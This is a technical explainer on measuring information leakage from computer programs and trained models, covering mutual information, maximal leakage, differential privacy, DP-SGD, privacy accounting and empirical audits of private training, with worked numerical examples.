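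Mutual information is also the drop in the adversary's uncertainty as measured by Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the secret. Smith used two short programs to show that this drop can be a poor guide to the risk that the adversary guesses the secret correctly. The secret in his example has 8k bits, or 64 bits when k = 8, and all its possible values are equally likely.

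The first program prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints the secret's last nine bits.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of a correct guess | slightly over 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵, about 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

Measured by mutual information, the first program is slightly safer, although it reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time. Mutual information is meaningful for an adversary who keeps guessing until they find the secret. Smith cites a result of Massey's which implies that this adversary needs more than ten quadrillion guesses on average against the first program. The average is so high because in seven cases out of eight the program prints 1 and the adversary has to search almost the whole range. That average is irrelevant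 to an adversary who needs to succeed only one time in eight.

Min-entropy leakage separates the two programs, but it misses other differences. A third program of Smith's prints everything except the last three bits of the secret, so it also leaks 61 bits. Its adversary never learns the whole secret but always narrows it down to eight values. If the adversary is allowed eight guesses, the third program is worse than the first. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be worse, because its adversary knows when it has learned the secret and can avoid guessing otherwise. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, conclude that no single measure suits every situation. Researchers have also defined families of measures that connect the two approaches. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, describe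 one that equals mutual information when its parameter α is 1 and maximal leakage when α = ∞.

### From mutual information to a success rate

Mutual information still limits every adversary's success. We can show this by comparing a real run of the system with a sham run, in which the adversary receives an observation produced by an unrelated secret. In the sham run the observation is useless, so the adversary's success rate is at most the prior success p₀. In the real run the success rate is q.

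Mutual information is the *divergence* between real and sham pairs of secret and observation. Divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and it measures how easily someone could tell the two kinds of pair apart. Whether the guess was right is a yes-or-no result computed from the pair and perhaps some coin tosses. The data-processing inequality holds for divergence as well, so the success rates can't differ by more than the pairs do:

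q log₂(q/p₀) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I.

If the sham success rate is below p₀, the true divergence is larger than the left side, so the inequality still holds. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) uses this link between success and mutual information as a basis for its privacy guarantees.

With p₀ = 0.5 and I = 0.125 bits, the largest q that satisfies the inequality is about 70.5%. This is slightly above the true maximum of 70% because the best adversary is right 67% of the time after a high reading and 75% after a low one. The inequality would be exact if the two rates were equal. When the chance of membership is one in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.044 bits and the inequality limits success to about 96.5%, although no adversary can exceed 90%.

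| Measure | Dependence on the prior | Half are members (true limit 70%) | One in ten is a member (true limit 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy leakage | Yes | 0.49 bits, limit 70% | 0 bits, limit 90% |
| g-leakage | Yes, and on the gain function | As above if only a correct guess counts | As above if only a correct guess counts |
| Maximal leakage | Only on which secrets are possible | 0.49 bits, limit 70% | 0.49 bits, limit vacuous |
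| Mutual information | Yes | 0.125 bits, limit 70.5% | 0.044 bits, limit 96.5% |

Figures in bits can't be compared across different measures. Suppose a system reports a fair coin toss correctly 51% of the time, one percentage point better than guessing. Its maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times its mutual information of 0.0003 bits. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and Issa and colleagues used systems of this type to prove that it can exceed any fixed multiple of mutual information.

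When there are many possible secrets, the inequality leads to a simpler formula, named after Robert Fano. If M secrets are equally likely, then

error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

The extra 1 covers the uncertainty about whether the guess was right, which is at most one bit. When there are only two possible secrets, the formula gives no useful limit, so it doesn't help with membership inference, but it can be informative for reconstruction.

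Fano's inequality limits the adversary's success rate to about 14% against Smith's first program, close to the true 12.5%. Against the second, the limit is about 16%, but the true rate is 1 in 36 quadrillion. Smith points out that the inequality can't be strengthened much in general, because a limit computed from mutual information alone must hold for every system with that mutual information, including those that, like the first program, sometimes print the whole secret. Such a limit is very loose for a system like the second program, and a designer can only tighten it by using more facts about the system.

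An adversary has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. If a system's maximal leakage is 1 bit, that chance rises to at most 2 in 10,000. If its mutual information is 1 bit, Fano's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 15%. The chance can in fact be far higher than 2 in 10,000, because a system that prints the PIN in 7.5% of runs and otherwise outputs nothing has a mutual information of 1 bit.

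### Rare leaks

An average leak can be small because every run leaks little or because a few runs leak everything. Suppose a system publishes a random 20-bit secret once in a thousand runs and prints a blank page the rest of the time. The mutual information between the secret and the output is only 20/1,000, or 0.02 bits. But if a million people use the system once each, it will publish the full secrets of about a thousand of them.

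Here, the conversion to a success rate partly reveals the risk, since it limits the adversary to about 0.2%. The true rate is about 0.1%, roughly a thousand times the prior rate of one in a million. Maximal leakage measures this increase directly, as 10 bits.

Maximal leakage is also an average, however, because it adds up the adversary's successes over all possible outputs. Issa and colleagues state in their threat model that the designer accepts that some outputs may reveal the secret, provided they are rare enough. This is reasonable for a chip that leaks a little through its timing millions of times a day, but less so for a hospital that trains a model once and releases it, because the patients' privacy depends on that single output.

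Some measures therefore apply to one output at a time. One is the pointwise version in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024), which concerns the number of guesses an adversary needs. For a single guess, observation o can multiply the adversary's chance of being right by at most maxₛ P(o | s)/P(o). This factor is 1 for the blank page and 2²⁰ for a page with the secret on it. In the membership example, it is 1.33 for a high reading and 1.5 for a low one, and the average, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 1.4.

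Limiting the worst output can be too strict a requirement, as Smith shows with a password checker. The checker has to accept the right password, and when it does, whoever typed the password knows it for certain. Judged by its worst output, every password checker is therefore as bad as a program that prints the password. But with about a million equally likely passwords, the checker accepts a random attempt about once in a million times, and one attempt raises the adversary's best chance of guessing the password only from one in a million to two in a million. Differential privacy in its strictest form limits every output, and one drawback is that it rules out mechanisms like this one.

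### Repeated observations

Adversaries often get more than one observation. In *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2020) prove for a version of maximal leakage that the total leakage is at most the sum of the leakages from each observation, provided that the observations depend on each other only through the data. This lets a designer analyse a complicated system piece by piece, though the sum can be much larger than the actual total leakage.

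If a developer releases two models trained afresh on the same records, each with a maximal leakage of log₂ 1.4, adding the leakages allows an adversary's success rate to rise by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, from 50% to 98%. The best adversary reaches only 74%. With a third model, the factor becomes 2.74, which puts the bound above 100% and so rules nothing out, although the true limit is about 77%. The sum is too high because the first model already reveals much of what the second and third reveal.

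How much the observations overlap depends on the system. Smith compares the password checker with a program that reveals whether a guess is too high or too low. Each leaks at most 1 bit from a single guess. With the second program, twenty guesses are enough to find a 20-bit password by repeatedly halving the range, so the leakage adds up to 20 bits. With the password checker, twenty guesses distinguish only 21 cases, or about 4.4 bits. A proof that adds up the leakage of each step gives a bound of 20 bits for both. Training a neural network can take many thousands of steps, so how a proof combines their leakage can determine whether the final bound is low enough to be informative.

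### Where the probabilities come from

All four measures require P(o | s), the probability of every output for every secret, but one crude limit requires only the number of possible outputs. A system with N possible outputs has a maximal leakage of at most log₂ N bits. If a classifier returns one of ten labels, one answer can raise the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN hidden in its training data at most tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. After four answers, the limit is 100%. If someone downloads a small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, the limit is 32 million bits, enough to store about 1,300 uncompressed CIFAR-10 photographs.

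Better limits are possible if the developer adds the randomness. Saeidian and colleagues studied PATE, a method in which a developer splits the sensitive records into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public data, the developer adds random noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. The adversary knows every record except one, and that record can affect only one teacher and therefore one vote. By the data-processing inequality, a limit on what the noisy labels reveal is also a limit on what the student reveals, however the student was trained.

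The leakage can then be calculated. Suppose there are 100 teachers and two possible labels, the noise on each count follows the Laplace distribution with scale 5 (which makes an error of a few votes common), and the unknown record could change its teacher's vote to either label. The winning label leaks at most about 0.13 bits about the record if the other 99 teachers are split 50 to 49, but less than a millionth of a bit if they are split 90 to 9, because one vote then almost never changes the result. Saeidian and colleagues proved that more agreement among the teachers means less leakage, for Laplace noise and many other common kinds.

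Ordinary training has no such step. If the observation is the released parameters, calculating maximal leakage requires the probability that training ends at each possible setting, with and without the record. The small network above has 2^32,000,000 settings. The randomness in training comes from the starting parameters and the order of the records, and it passes through thousands of steps in which each change to the parameters affects all later gradients. Nobody has a formula for the resulting probabilities.

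Counting how often training ends at each parameter setting doesn't help either. Issa and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which here are the parameter settings. A developer who trained this network a million times would probably never see the same parameters twice.

The leakage is easy to calculate for an adversary who knows all the other records and every random choice made in training. This adversary can train the network twice, once with the record and once without it, and compare both results with the released model. Unless the two results are identical, the adversary is always right, so the leakage is the full 1 bit and no useful limit exists. Most real adversaries don't know the random choices. The true limit for them may be much lower, but calculating it requires the probabilities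 that nobody can write down.

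## How does differential privacy limit attacks on a trained network?

A developer can add random noise of a known size during training. A proof then needs only the probabilities of the noise, not those of ordinary training, which nobody can write down. *Differential privacy* (DP) specifies how much the noise has to hide.

Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

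P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all neighbours D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs. For example, S could be the set of all networks that are more than 90% confident about a certain patient's diagnosis. Adding or removing her record can then multiply the probability of getting such a network by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee.

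The model in the first section reports high confidence with probability 0.8 for members and 0.4 for non-members, which differ by a factor of 2. It reports low confidence with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, which differ by a factor of 3. If these figures hold whatever the other records are, the model satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. It also satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.4, because neither probability changes by more than 0.4. Any system that satisfies the definition does so for many pairs of ε and δ.

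A large δ can be dangerous. Suppose a system publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but if δ is 1 in 100,000 and there are 50,000 records, the chance that it publishes at least one of them is 39%. Researchers therefore usually recommend a δ well below one divided by the number of records. The noise in private training fails less severely than this system. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that one can often make δ much smaller with only a minor effect on ε.

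### From ε to a success rate

Like the limits in the previous section, the guarantee still holds after any later processing. Suppose an adversary runs a program on the network, and let S be the set of networks for which the program produces a certain result. The definition covers every S, so the same inequality holds for the result. If the program makes random choices, the argument works for each outcome of those choices and therefore also on average. People can query the network, compress it or train it further on other data without raising ε, as long as they don't go back to the private records.

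A limit on membership inference follows in a few lines. A fair coin decides whether the target record is in the training set, and the adversary answers "member" whenever the network is in S. Let t be the probability of this answer for a member and f the probability for a non-member, so the success rate is (t + 1 − f)/2. The definition gives t ≤ e^ε f + δ. Applied to the answer "non-member", it gives 1 − f ≤ e^ε (1 − t) + δ. Adding the two and dividing by 2 gives

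success rate ≤ e^ε × error rate + δ,

and since the error rate is 1 minus the success rate,

success rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses this formula to compare guarantees. With a negligible δ, no adversary can be right more than 73.1% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is almost vacuous. These limits hold even for an adversary who knows, or chose, every other record, because the definition covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets.

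For the two-outcome model, ε = ln 3 gives a limit of 75%, although the true maximum is 70%. The factor of 3 applies only to low readings in this model, but the formula must also cover systems where it applies to both low and high readings. One such system reports membership correctly 75% of the time, so 75% is the lowest limit that ε alone can guarantee. The other pair, ε = 0 and δ = 0.4, gives a limit of exactly 70%.

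Earlier conversions from ε were looser. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists several. A formula from 2018, e^ε/2, exceeds 100% once ε is above 0.69. One from 2019 gives 81.6% at ε = 1, and one from 2020 matches the formula above. The bounds tightened because the proofs improved, not because the privacy guarantee changed.

### Training with noise

The standard private training method is DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made it practical for neural networks by building on earlier work with noisy gradients. Each training step has four parts:

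1. The program forms a batch by including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. It computes the gradient of each record in the batch separately. A gradient is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. If the arrow is longer than a fixed length C, the program shortens it to C and keeps its direction. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
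4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the parameters.

Given the current parameters, the noisy sum follows a bell curve of known width centred on the true sum. Clipping ensures that adding one record moves the centre by at most C. We can therefore use σ alone to calculate how well an adversary could at best distinguish the curves with and without that record, without knowing anything about the network. The last step computes the update from the noisy sum alone, so it reveals nothing further.

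The differential privacy guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so inspecting a finished network can't establish it. If one developer trained a network with DP-SGD and another reached identical parameters without it, only the first would have a guarantee.

The training procedure also has to match the one in the proof. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the records and divided them into batches because this was faster, but their proof assumes that the program picks each record independently. A similar mismatch undermined the Bluetooth proof, though nobody has exploited this one. Google's engineers used sampling close to what the proof assumes when they trained VaultGemma, a private language model discussed below.

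### Adding up the privacy loss

Training takes thousands of steps, and each reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest rule adds up the ε of every step, but the sum soon becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful. In an example from Abadi and colleagues with 10,000 steps, q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this rule gives an ε of more than 200.

The simple rule is loose because it assumes the worst outcome in every step. The *privacy loss* of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the record, and it varies with the noise. In some steps the output is more likely with the record and in others without it, so the losses partly cancel. Their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

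Abadi and colleagues' *moments accountant* uses this. For a range of positive numbers λ, it calculates the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss) in each step. These logarithms add up over the steps to a total α(λ), and the whole run then satisfies the definition for any ε with

δ = e^(α(λ) − λε).

The accountant chooses the λ that gives the smallest δ.

In the example, the best general rule available before 2016 gave ε = 9.34, which limits membership inference to 99.99%. The moments accountant gives ε = 1.26, which lowers the limit to 78%. Both values are for the same training run with the same noise, so the first limit was nearly vacuous only because the proof was loose. Mokhtari and colleagues say that later accountants are essentially exact, and warn that a paper can seem to report progress just by switching to a better accountant.

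### Why the proof assumes the worst record

A developer could train normally and add noise once, to the finished parameters, but would need to know how far one record can move them. Mathematicians can bound that distance for some simple models, whose loss has a single valley. The loss of a deep network is *non-convex*, with many valleys, and one record could tip the training into a different one. Zhu and colleagues point out that calculating the largest possible effect exactly is intractable in general. Abadi and colleagues expected that adding enough noise to cover a cautious estimate of that effect would destroy the model's usefulness.

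DP-SGD avoids this calculation by clipping each record's gradient to length at most C, so no record can add more than C to the sum, whatever the network. But the proof uses only this limit, so it assumes that a record's gradient has the full length C in every batch that contains the record. Many records produce only small gradients once the network has learned to classify them, and their privacy loss may then be much smaller than the proof allows.

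The proof also assumes that the adversary sees the parameters after every step. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) say that it is often more realistic to assume that the adversary sees only the final model, or can only query it. The true ε for such an adversary may be lower, though audits have come close to the proved value in some settings. Even a precise calculation for one dataset would not establish a smaller ε, because the definition requires the inequality to hold for every dataset.

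### Training on a random part of the data

The limits so far assume that half of the candidate records are members. Thudi and colleagues proved a limit for other priors. It applies to the adversary's precision, the probability that a record really is a member when the adversary says so. If δ = 0, observing the network can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. With a prior probability p, precision is therefore at most

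1/(1 + e^(−ε)(1 − p)/p).

For the two-outcome model with one member in ten, the odds of membership start at 1 to 9 and can rise to at most 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A high reading raises the probability only to about 18%.

A developer can make p small by drawing the training set at random from a larger pool. If each record in the pool has a 1% chance of selection and ε = 2, an adversary who claims that a record was selected is right at most 6.9% of the time, and so can't be confident about any record. Much of this protection comes from the low prior, since the network may still raise the adversary's estimate almost sevenfold.

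Random selection also helps to hide whether a person was in the pool. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard formula by which selection reduces ε for the pool to ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), or about 0.06 here. An adversary who starts with even odds could then guess correctly whether someone was in the pool at most 51.5% of the time. The drawback is that the developer trains on only 1% of the data.

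Smaller reductions in the share of records used for training can even improve accuracy. Thudi and colleagues varied this share while keeping the limit on precision fixed. A smaller share allows a larger ε for the same limit, and therefore less noise. Accuracy tended to be highest with about 30% of the records on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, and was often highest with half on a simpler collection of handwritten digits.

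The limit on precision fails when δ is above zero, as it always is for DP-SGD. Thudi and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model trained for one step. The target record lowers the parameter by 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 4 makes the step private with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An adversary who says "member" only when the parameter's value is extremely low can be as certain as they like. But to be 99% certain, they would need a value more than 18 standard deviations below the expected one, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. The limit on the overall success rate still holds because such rare values hardly affect that rate.

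### The cost in accuracy

Noise and clipping distort the gradients, and each additional training step uses some of the privacy budget. Rao and colleagues compare their results with those of De and colleagues, who in 2022 used DP-SGD to train networks only on CIFAR-10. The table also gives the limit on membership inference for each ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Limit on membership inference | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
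|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 81.4% |
| No privacy | None | Over 95% |

According to Modi and colleagues, the best accuracy achieved at ε near 1 in that period was about 60%, compared with over 99% without privacy. A developer could therefore have an informative guarantee or a fairly accurate classifier, but not both. They also say that no later algorithm offers a better compromise between accuracy and proved privacy than DP-SGD.

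Higher accuracy usually comes with a narrower guarantee. Mokhtari and colleagues reached about 69% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 without other data. They reached 94.7% at ε = 1 by starting with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, but that guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not the people or objects in ImageNet. Public photographs also help less when the private images look different. On retinal scans, the same approach scored about 70% at ε = 1 and 81% at ε = 8, compared with 84% without privacy, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

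The protection also depends on what counts as one record. Mokhtari and colleagues tested chest X-rays as well, using a collection of 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 images per patient. Their definition protects one image at a time. By the general rule for groups of records, ε is four times as large for a patient with four images. At ε = 1 per image, the limit on an attacker's chance of correctly telling whether images were in the training set rises from 73% for one image to 98% for all four.

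Rao and colleagues report 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without other data, far above earlier results. They protect only the image and treat its label as public, which is reasonable if the label is, for example, a diagnosis already on a public register, but not if the diagnosis is what needs protecting. Their proof also seems to have a gap. They randomise the network's output for each image and treat the rest of the training step as processing of that output alone. But computing the gradient back through the network's layers uses the original image again. The claimed ε doesn't follow unless a proof covers this second use.

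### A private language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). An adversary could therefore guess correctly whether a given sequence was in the training data at most 88% of the time. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or almost 13 billion sequences, so δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences. Researchers usually recommend a smaller δ than that.

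The model can learn despite so much noise because each batch contains about 518,000 sequences. Each sequence adds a vector of length at most C to the sum of the gradients. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.61C in each of a billion coordinates, which gives it a total length of about 19,000C. If all the gradients in a batch point in the same direction, their sum can be up to 518,000C long, so patterns that many sequences share can stand out from the noise. A single sequence is hard to detect, partly because it has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch.

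The result is much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without DP:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's engineers compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the factual accuracy of longer answers. On topics in artificial intelligence, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2.

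The guarantee covers individual sequences rather than people or facts. Google's engineers split long documents over several sequences and included some documents up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate record. For a short document with seven copies, the general rule for groups gives an ε of 14, which rules out almost nothing. The guarantee is similarly weak for a telephone number that appears on dozens of web pages, even though each page alone is protected at ε ≤ 2.

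## Do real attacks reach the limits proved for private training?

The accounting for DP-SGD gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower limit, because an attack that succeeds often enough rules out a small ε. When the two limits nearly meet, a better proof can't lower ε by much unless it assumes a weaker adversary. When they are far apart, the proof may be loose, or the auditor may have missed a stronger attack.

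### From error rates to a lower limit

The auditor chooses a dataset and a canary, trains many models with the canary and many without it, and runs the attack on each. Let t be the share of models trained with the canary that the attack labels "member", and f the share of the other models that it labels the same way. Rearranging the inequality t ≤ e^ε f + δ from the previous section gives

ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

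The same reasoning applied to the answer "non-member" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − f − δ)/(1 − t)), and the auditor uses the larger of the two lower bounds.

In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Song and colleagues applied this to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their simplest attack answers "member" when the network's loss on the record is low. It did so for 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of the others, a ratio of 8.5, which would put ε at 2.1 or more. But with 1,000 models of each kind, these rates come from only 17 correct answers and 2 false ones, so chance could have produced much of the difference. The auditor therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval for each rate and uses the low end for t, about 1%, and the high end for f, about 0.7%. This reduces the lower limit on ε to 0.31.

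The formula rewards attacks that seldom answer "member" but are reliable when they do. This one is right only 50.75% of the time overall.

The number of models also limits what an audit can prove. Even an attack that made no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. To prove that ε is at least 8, an auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind and an attack that again made no mistakes.

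### Giving the adversary more power

Nasr and colleagues gave the adversary more and more of the powers the proof allows, to find out whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose. The table gives some of their results. The datasets and the values of ε differ, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

| What the adversary can do | Proved ε | Lower limit from the audit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
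| Query the final model about an ordinary record | 4 | 0.31 | 8% |
| Design the record and see every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Design a new record for every step | 2 | 0.37 | 19% |
| Insert a gradient directly | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Insert a gradient and choose all the other data | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

Seeing the intermediate models helped surprisingly little. An adversary who had designed the record did almost as well with the final model alone.

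Controlling the gradient helped the adversary more. The adversary picks parameters that training hardly changes and inserts a gradient of the full length C that pushes half of them up and the other half down. It then checks whether the two halves have moved apart. Other records still disturb this measurement, so Nasr and colleagues removed the influence of those records in the last test. They labelled random inputs with the network's own predictions, which left almost nothing for the network to learn from those inputs, and set the learning rate to zero so that the network never changed. The proof has to cover this setup even though nobody would train a model this way.

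The result of 3.6 leaves little room for better accounting to lower the proven bound. Nasr and colleagues conclude that better analysis alone will no longer bring improvements like the one from the moments accountant, and that lowering the bound further requires a different algorithm or a more restricted adversary.

Tight audits don't require an artificial dataset. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues achieved them on ordinary datasets in 2023, with an adversary who could insert gradients and watch every step. When the adversary could only insert an image into CIFAR-10 and see the final model, the same researchers measured about 1.6 where the proof allowed 8. Most of the remaining gap therefore depends on whether the adversary controls gradients or only records.

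### Seeing only the final model

A proof might give a smaller ε if it assumed that the adversary sees only the final model. Such proofs exist for some *convex* losses, which have a single valley. In a one-parameter example, each training step halves the parameter's distance from the bottom of the valley, adds 1 if the target record is present, and adds noise with standard deviation σ. The effects of old steps fade, so the record never shifts the final value by more than 2, while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows to about 1.15σ. However long training lasts, the average final values with and without the record are at most 1.73/σ standard deviations apart. An adversary who sees every step gets a new measurement each time, and combining 100 of them separates the two cases by 10/σ standard deviations.

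When the loss is non-convex, the effects of old training steps need not fade. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that hiding the intermediate models does not improve the privacy guarantee for non-convex losses in general. A single contrived loss function is enough to prove this, so the theorem doesn't establish how much an ordinary image classifier leaks.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro looked for that leakage with an adversary who sees only the final parameters and plants a blank image in the data. They added one power that earlier audits had not exploited, the choice of the network's starting parameters. The proof allows any starting point, and a developer who starts from a public network may get one that a stranger has prepared. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the network without privacy on separate data, so that ordinary images produced small gradients and the blank image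 stood out. With a proved ε of 10, they measured:

| Dataset | Random starting parameters | Prepared starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

On samples of only 1,000 images, the figures for prepared parameters rose to 7.21 and 6.95. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only the last layer of a public network, they measured 9.33 (their introduction gives 8.30). Training a last layer is a convex problem, so convexity alone doesn't seem to guarantee much extra privacy. But when they trained the whole network with a proved ε of 1, they measured almost nothing, probably in part because they had too few models.

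In all these experiments, every batch contained the whole dataset. Annamalai and De Cristofaro say it is still unknown whether audits of the final model can be tight when the program draws batches at random. They cite Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, who found a significant gap with random batches when the adversary could insert gradients but saw only the final model. But Modi and colleagues count the same work among the nearly tight audits. The two summaries may refer to different experiments.

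### How 200 models can suggest an ε above 6

Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained 100 models of each kind per audit. With so few, the formula for ε can't prove more than about 3.3, even if the attack makes no mistakes. They got higher figures by assuming that the evidence for membership follows two bell curves of equal width, one for models with the canary and one for models without. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

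μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − Φ⁻¹(1 − t),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Once μ is known, ε follows for any δ, so the auditor can calculate how often very rare and revealing outputs occur without observing any.

This shortcut is exact if every batch contains the whole dataset and the adversary sees every step. Modi and colleagues show by counterexample that it can fail when batches are random or the intermediate models are hidden. They also criticise a second shortcut, which is to try many thresholds for the attack and report the best one without testing it on new models. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used both shortcuts and acknowledge that the second is not strictly valid. Their figures of 6.48 and 4.96 are therefore estimates rather than proved lower limits.

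Modi and colleagues measured how much the shortcuts matter. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST with a proved ε of 10 and a blank canary, then analysed the same models in four ways:

| | Best threshold on the same models | Threshold tested on separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming bell curves | 4.01 | 2.31 |
| Formula for ε only | 1.44 | 0.89 |

Only 0.89 is a lower limit that holds without further assumptions. Much of the difference between 0.89 and 4.01 may be real leakage that would take more than 1,000 models to prove.

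Summarizing the bell curves with ε and δ also loses precision that no audit can restore. If every batch contains the whole dataset, an ε of 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 2. The best way to tell the two curves apart is to set a threshold halfway between them, which is right 84% of the time when a fair coin decides whether the record is included. Even an adversary with every power the proof allows can't do better, although the formula in the previous section gives a limit of 99.995%. With a small δ, ε mainly describes rare outputs that nearly reveal whether the record was included, and the formula treats every output as if it were that revealing. A developer who publishes only ε and δ therefore makes the model look far more vulnerable to membership inference, on average, than the proof implies.

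### Audits from a single training run

Training hundreds of copies of a large model takes too much compute. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and guesses after training which ones were included. Each canary provides a trial that would otherwise require training a separate pair of models.

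*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps a score for each canary, because reducing it to one guess discards information. At every step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction. The score is the sum of these measurements divided by √T, where T is the number of steps. The scores of absent canaries follow a bell curve centred on 0. A canary that is present contributes C in each batch that includes it, so its score is centred on √T × qC, where q is again the sampling probability. The auditor estimates the centre and width of both curves, calculates a confidence region for these four numbers, and reports the smallest ε consistent with that region.

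On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, this audit recovered an ε of about 6.7, or 84% of the limit. An improved version of the guessing method recovered 4.7, and the original method recovered 3.3. All three figures come from the same kind of training, so the gap between 3.3 and 6.7 came from how the scores were analyzed, not from how private the model was.

The adversary in this audit is again very powerful: it sees every noisy gradient and inserts canaries as gradients. The calculation also assumes that the other records' gradients have no component in the canary's direction, an assumption Agrawal and colleagues checked by experiment. Modi and colleagues ran a single-run audit on CIFAR-10 with 500 mislabelled images as canaries and recovered only 0.20, against a proved limit of 10.

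Agrawal and colleagues' formula also applies to the example from Abadi and colleagues. With 10,000 steps, q = 0.01 and noise of 4C, the centre shifts by 100 × 0.01 × C = C, a quarter of a standard deviation. The best adversary would be right about 55% of the time, well below the 78% limit from the moments accountant.

### When the program differs from the proof

An audit can also expose mistakes. If its lower limit exceeds the proved ε by more than chance can explain, the program doesn't do what the proof assumes. Researchers have found such mistakes in several implementations of DP-SGD.

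The standard proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients but not its division by the actual or expected batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this mismatch affects much of the field. Dividing by a fixed number reveals nothing extra, and the previous section assumed the divisor was fixed. But the expected batch size is q times the number of records, so adding a record changes it slightly.

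Suppose every batch contains all N records. The program divides by N without the target record and by N + 1 with it, so the noise is slightly narrower when the record is present. With 50,000 records, the difference is about one part in 50,000, which is too small to detect from one parameter. But each parameter receives its own noise, so an adversary who knows the other records can subtract their gradients and measure the width of the noise across the whole network. By a rough calculation, detecting the difference in one step takes about N²/2 parameters, which is 500,000 for 1,000 records and 1.25 billion for 50,000. Over 1,000 steps, 1.25 million parameters would be enough for 50,000 records.

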